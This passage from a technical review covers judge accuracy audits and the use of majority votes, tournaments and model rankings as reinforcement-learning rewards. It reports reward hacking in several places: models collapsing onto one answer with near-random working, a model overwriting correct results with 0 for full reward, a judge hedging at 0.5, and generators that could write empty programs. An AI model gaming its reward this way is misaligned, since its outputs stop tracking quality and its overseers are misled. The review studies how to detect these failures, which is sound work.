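With 620 pairs, the judge passes if it is right on at least 331. Detecting an accuracy of 0.60 takes about 150 pairs, and detecting 0.70 takes about 40. Repeated calls on the same pair don't count towards these totals. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 0.55 appears as 0.545, and the audit needs about 760 pairs.

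Small audits can miss a problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is not a statistically significant bias. But 29 questions would usually be too few to detect a true rate of 59%. Measuring recovery also takes many labels. When Landesberg estimated GPT-5's recovery from labels for a tenth of the 5,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval ran from 17.3% to 29.1%.

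A judge with an accuracy of 0.55 also doesn't improve selection much. If 20% of the candidates are correct, the knockout recursion gives a success rate of 27% with 16 candidates, compared with 53% at an accuracy of 0.7. An operator who needs a large improvement should test for the accuracy that would produce it, which takes fewer labels than testing for 0.55.

### Labelling the hardest pairs

A judge's accuracy on random pairs is a poor estimate of its accuracy in the matches that decide a bracket. In Landesberg's pairwise test, GPT-5 was right on 94.1% of pairs with a large difference in quality and 66.3% of those with a small one. Unlike the late rounds of a bracket, a random sample may consist mostly of easy pairs with large differences.

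Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, 63% are obviously wrong and 7% are subtly wrong. The judge prefers a correct or subtly wrong candidate to an obviously wrong one 95% of the time, but it prefers a correct candidate to a subtly wrong one only 40% of the time. In the first round, 10% of the matches between a correct and an incorrect candidate involve a subtly wrong one, and the judge's accuracy in matches between correct and incorrect candidates is 89.5%. In the final of a 16-candidate bracket, that share is about 80% and accuracy is 51%. The bracket returns a correct answer 73% of the time, but someone who measured the judge's accuracy on random pairs and assumed it held in every round would have predicted 95%.

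The operator should label two samples of pairs and report the results separately. One sample is random, and the other comes from the last two rounds of trial brackets. The second sample should include pairs whether or not the verdict looks doubtful, because a confident mistake does the same damage. If exactly one of the last two candidates is correct, that pair can go straight into the audit. If both are wrong but the pool contained a correct candidate, the operator should pair the winner with a correct candidate that the bracket eliminated, and label that pair. These added pairs show which errors the judge makes, but the operator should leave them out of the accuracy estimate because the judge's own mistakes determined which pairs were added.

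## Selection results used as training rewards

When a selection procedure picks a wrong output, the mistake normally affects only that answer, because the model doesn't change. Some developers use the result of a vote or tournament to train the model that generated the candidates. A mistake then makes similar wrong outputs more likely in later pools, so it can lower coverage as well as the selection rate.

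These developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several outputs, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that received higher rewards. Most use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output's reward with the average for all outputs to the same question. Outputs with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If every output gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

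### Agreement with the majority as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without their answer key. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer served as the label. A response received a reward of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 otherwise. Training used 32 of the 64 responses.

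Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, although the other five models in the main test improved there.

After training, the model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the lead was more than 20 points on a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The method takes a new vote at every step, and the vote improves along with the model, so the original vote doesn't limit the result.

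Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 32.5% of the second-hardest level, which is odd if difficulty was what limited it. Training cut its average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. Many early failures may have been responses that ran to the 3,072-token limit or never stated a clear answer, and training on votes can correct these faults on every question at once. Accuracy rose 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model lacking the knowledge that harder problems need.

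### One update with a wrong majority

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 30% of the time. With enough samples, the first answer wins the vote and is treated as correct, so it gets a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the first answer's reward is 0.6 above average and the other two are 0.4 below it.

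The update can be computed by hand if the model stores one adjustable score per answer and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. With a step size of 1, a basic training step changes each score by the answer's probability times (its reward minus the average reward). The wrong answer's score rises by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the other two fall by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 each.

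| Answer | Before | After one step | After three steps | After one step with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, most common | 40% | 49% | 67% | 36% |
| Correct | 30% | 26% | 17% | 37% |
| Third answer | 30% | 26% | 17% | 27% |

One training step with the correct label would have made the correct answer the most common. Three steps with the wrong label reduce the coverage of a pool of eight from 94% to 77%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in general that, for a single question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 under this reward, whether or not that answer is correct.

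The damage is slower when wrong answers are scattered. If the most common wrong answer has only 17% of the votes, the correct one has 5% and the rest are all different, the same step raises the most common wrong answer to just 19%. Most of the rewards are also right, because the scattered wrong answers correctly receive 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". At the start of training on the American Invitational problems, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. However, on a question with a wrong label, every response that receives a 1 is wrong.

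### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The calculation above treats a question in isolation, but a training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies them to shared parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

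In the first batch for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

Their theory compares the update from majority labels with the update from the answer key. Let R be the size of the part that points in an unrelated direction, relative to the size of the answer-key update. Then

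R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g],

where B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong majority. The typical sizes of one question's error and of its answer-key update are s_e and s_g. The average alignment between the errors on different questions is ρ_e, and the average alignment between their answer-key updates is ρ_g.

In a batch of 256 with 30% wrong labels, equal sizes and ρ_g = 0.02, R is 0.22 if the errors are unrelated to one another, and it shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct updates, R is 0.35 and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch. The most important factor is whether the errors on different questions push the model in the same direction.

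On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were no more aligned than the updates from a random reward. Across five models, the expected update from majority-vote rewards pointed in the same direction as the update from answer-key rewards, within the margin of error. Randomly flipping 30% of the correct rewards also did not change the direction, but flipping 30% by a common rule based on response length changed it.

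These comparisons describe single updates. Over a full run, training with the answer key still produced the more accurate majority vote on new problems. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when many outputs share the same error, as with a common misconception, or when the model trains on the same questions repeatedly and errors accumulate.

### Collapse onto one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models for longer with the same reward. When trained on two sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched the peak accuracy it reached with the answer key. When it was trained on a third set, DAPO, its accuracy on new problems at first kept up with that of the model trained with the answer key. It then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and fell, while the model trained with the answer key continued to improve.

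Agreement among the responses jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal for the reward, because responses that all give the same answer agree completely.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to both a problem about dissolving sugar and a problem about a rotating wheel. Its working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but the model replaced them with 0 and received the full reward.

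At 16 questions per step, 600 steps use about 9,600 of the 17,398 problems in DAPO. Accuracy therefore peaked before the model had gone through the set once, so repeated questions can't be the whole explanation. Wilson and colleagues' condition suggests another cause. Once one answer starts to win on unrelated questions, the errors on those questions all reward the same habit and no longer cancel. A batch of 16 also averages out less noise than a batch of 256, although noise partly cancels over successive steps too.

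The collapse has occurred in more than one experiment. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found a sharp decline under majority-vote training with three Qwen models, while its own method, which also uses rephrased versions of the questions, remained stable. Other proposed remedies change which answers earn a reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with tools so that a popular wrong answer need not become the label, which requires evidence from outside the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority as the label only if it meets strict criteria, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. This method can still accept a wrong answer that the model gives confidently.

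### Brackets as rewards for long reports

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tournament brackets to reward research reports, since voting can't provide a reward when no two reports are alike. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the web and wrote eight reports per request. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for that request.

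In the simplest version, the reports play a knockout and earn one point per win. A single bracket of eight separates them poorly. Four reports score 0, two score 1, one scores 2 and the winner scores 3. This hardly matters for picking a winner, but in training every report needs a reward, and a good report that meets the eventual winner in the first round gets the same 0 as the worst one. Yang and colleagues therefore reshuffle the reports, run more brackets and add up the points. They convert each total s into a reward,

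reward = (s − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total),

and add 1 if the report follows the required format. If the totals range from 0 to 7, a report with 4 points gets 0.57 before the format bonus.

Running three brackets takes 21 judge calls, while comparing every pair takes 28. After one pass through the training data, the model trained on results from three brackets scored 52.28 on Deep Research Bench, a set of report-writing tasks, compared with 46.25 for the model trained on win rates from every pair. Training with three brackets also took less time, 68 hours instead of 89.

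The number of calls is unlikely to explain that lead, as the next table shows.

| Reward | Judge calls per request | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One bracket | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two brackets | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three brackets | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four brackets | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

Using three brackets gave the best score after one pass and the worst after two. Four brackets did no better than comparing every pair after one pass but gave the highest score after two. Unless otherwise stated, each result comes from a single training run, so much of this variation could be chance. Yang and colleagues also tested groups of four reports with two winners each. The 6.03-point lead comes from the best of the ten tournament settings. Across all ten, the average score was 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two,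 each only about one point above the score from comparing every pair.

After one pass, Yang and colleagues also scored the models with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a judge that took no part in training. The model trained on every pair scored 35.50, while four models trained with the groups of four scored between 38.64 and 43.06.

The evidence for comparison over separate scoring is stronger. The five methods that scored each report separately averaged 38.98 after one pass, and the new judge also ranked all five below both kinds of comparison.

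### Ranking failed attempts at software bugs

Tests can show whether a program fixes a bug, but they give the same score of 0 to an attempt that nearly worked and one that never found the right file. When all eight attempts at a bug fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the model compare its own attempts.

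The tests first divide the attempts into those that pass and those that fail, and the model compares attempts only within each group. For a group of n attempts, where n is five or more, the comparisons follow a Swiss schedule of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 rounds, capped at a full round robin. A group of eight takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons instead of the 28 in a full round robin. In smaller groups, the model compares every pair. It also labels each preference as slight, clear or strong, and a Bradley–Terry fit uses these labels as weights.

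In the main setting, only failed attempts receive the extra reward, which lies between −0.15 and 0.15. A passing attempt gets 1, so even a bad judgment can't place a failed attempt above a passing one. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within the group, which would magnify small differences among eight failures until they counted as much as the difference between passing and failing. Wu and colleagues avoided this by training with a related method that doesn't divide by the spread.

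Qwen3-14B fixed 34.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified after 400 training steps with extra rewards based on the model's rankings of failed attempts. When it trained on test results alone, it fixed 32.1%, or 13 fewer of the 500 bugs. In a shorter run, the rankings gave 33.2%, tests alone 31.0% and random extra rewards of the same size 30.9%, so the gain depended on the content of the rankings. Ranking the passing attempts as well didn't help further.

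This judge had more information than most. Its input included the test results and a reference fix for every training bug, and the model didn't have that fix while working on the bug. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can rank its own failures on problems nobody has solved.

### Training the generator and the judge together

In the experiments above, no reward depended on whether the judge was right. Singh and colleagues, whose V1 schedule chooses among programs, also trained one model to both write and compare programs. Tests determined both rewards. The model earned a reward of 1 for writing a program that passed all of them. As judge, it scored each program in a pair, and the scores were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It earned a reward only for scores within 0.2 of 1 for a correct program or within 0.2 of 0 for an incorrect one.

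The researchers added the 0.2 limit because the judge had learned to play it safe by giving scores of 0.5. Without the limit, the reward for each program is one minus the error in the judge's score. A judge that can't tell whether a program is correct gets an average reward of 0.5 if it guesses 0 or 1, but a guaranteed reward of 0.5 if it gives a score of 0.5. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns no reward.

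The model could also raise the judging reward by writing worse programs. If the judge trained on pairs of incorrect programs, the generator could start writing empty ones, which are easy to recognise as wrong. Singh and colleagues stopped this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

With both fixes, joint training improved the generated programs even without selection. Single-sample accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on LiveCodeBench-v5, 2.7 points higher on v6 and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests (about 14 of 165 problems). Both methods used eight outputs per problem, but joint training used four of them for judging, so it achieved these gains with half as many programs.

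Selection also improved. Choosing among 16 programs on LiveCodeBench-v5 gave 53.9% accuracy after joint training with pairs, compared with 47.4% after joint training with separate scores. The judge did worse when it trained on programs saved from the original model, which fits the earlier finding that trained judges lose accuracy as the models they judge improve.

### Detecting a reward that rises without quality

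Each group of researchers needed some evidence of quality besides the reward itself.

| Method | Source of the reward | Main check on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Majority vote | Answer keys for the training questions and other benchmarks |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | Answer keys for three contests not used in training |
| Yang and colleagues | Judge's brackets | Scores from a second judge, and a medical benchmark |
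| Wu and colleagues | Tests and the model's own rankings | Tests on new bugs, and a comparison with random rewards |
| Singh and colleagues | Tests | Tests on new programming problems |

A majority-vote reward rises both when the model improves and when it collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that a sudden jump in the distance between the trained model's output probabilities and the original model's can warn of collapse without any labels. An operator could also count how often the same answer wins on unrelated questions. Neither sign would reveal a model that grows more confident in a different wrong answer to each question. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy falls on a small labelled set. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a collapse but not a slow decline.

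A tournament reward can't show whether the model is improving, because the best report in each group always gets the maximum and the worst gets the minimum, however good the group is overall. Yang and colleagues therefore monitored the reward only to check that training was running normally. An operator could compare current reports with those from an earlier version of the model, but if the judge rewards the wrong qualities, that comparison would show progress too. A second judge helps if it has different weaknesses, but Yang and colleagues' two judges are both Qwen models, so they may share some.

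Wu and colleagues tested the judge during training by having another company's model, Kimi K2.5, judge 200 of the same pairs every ten steps. Agreement between the two was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, on a measure where random verdicts would score about 0.5, and it fell somewhat late in training. The model being trained still fixed more bugs over that period, but tests supplied most of its reward. If a judge supplied all of the reward, a similar decline would be a reason to stop and have people label some of the disputed pairs.
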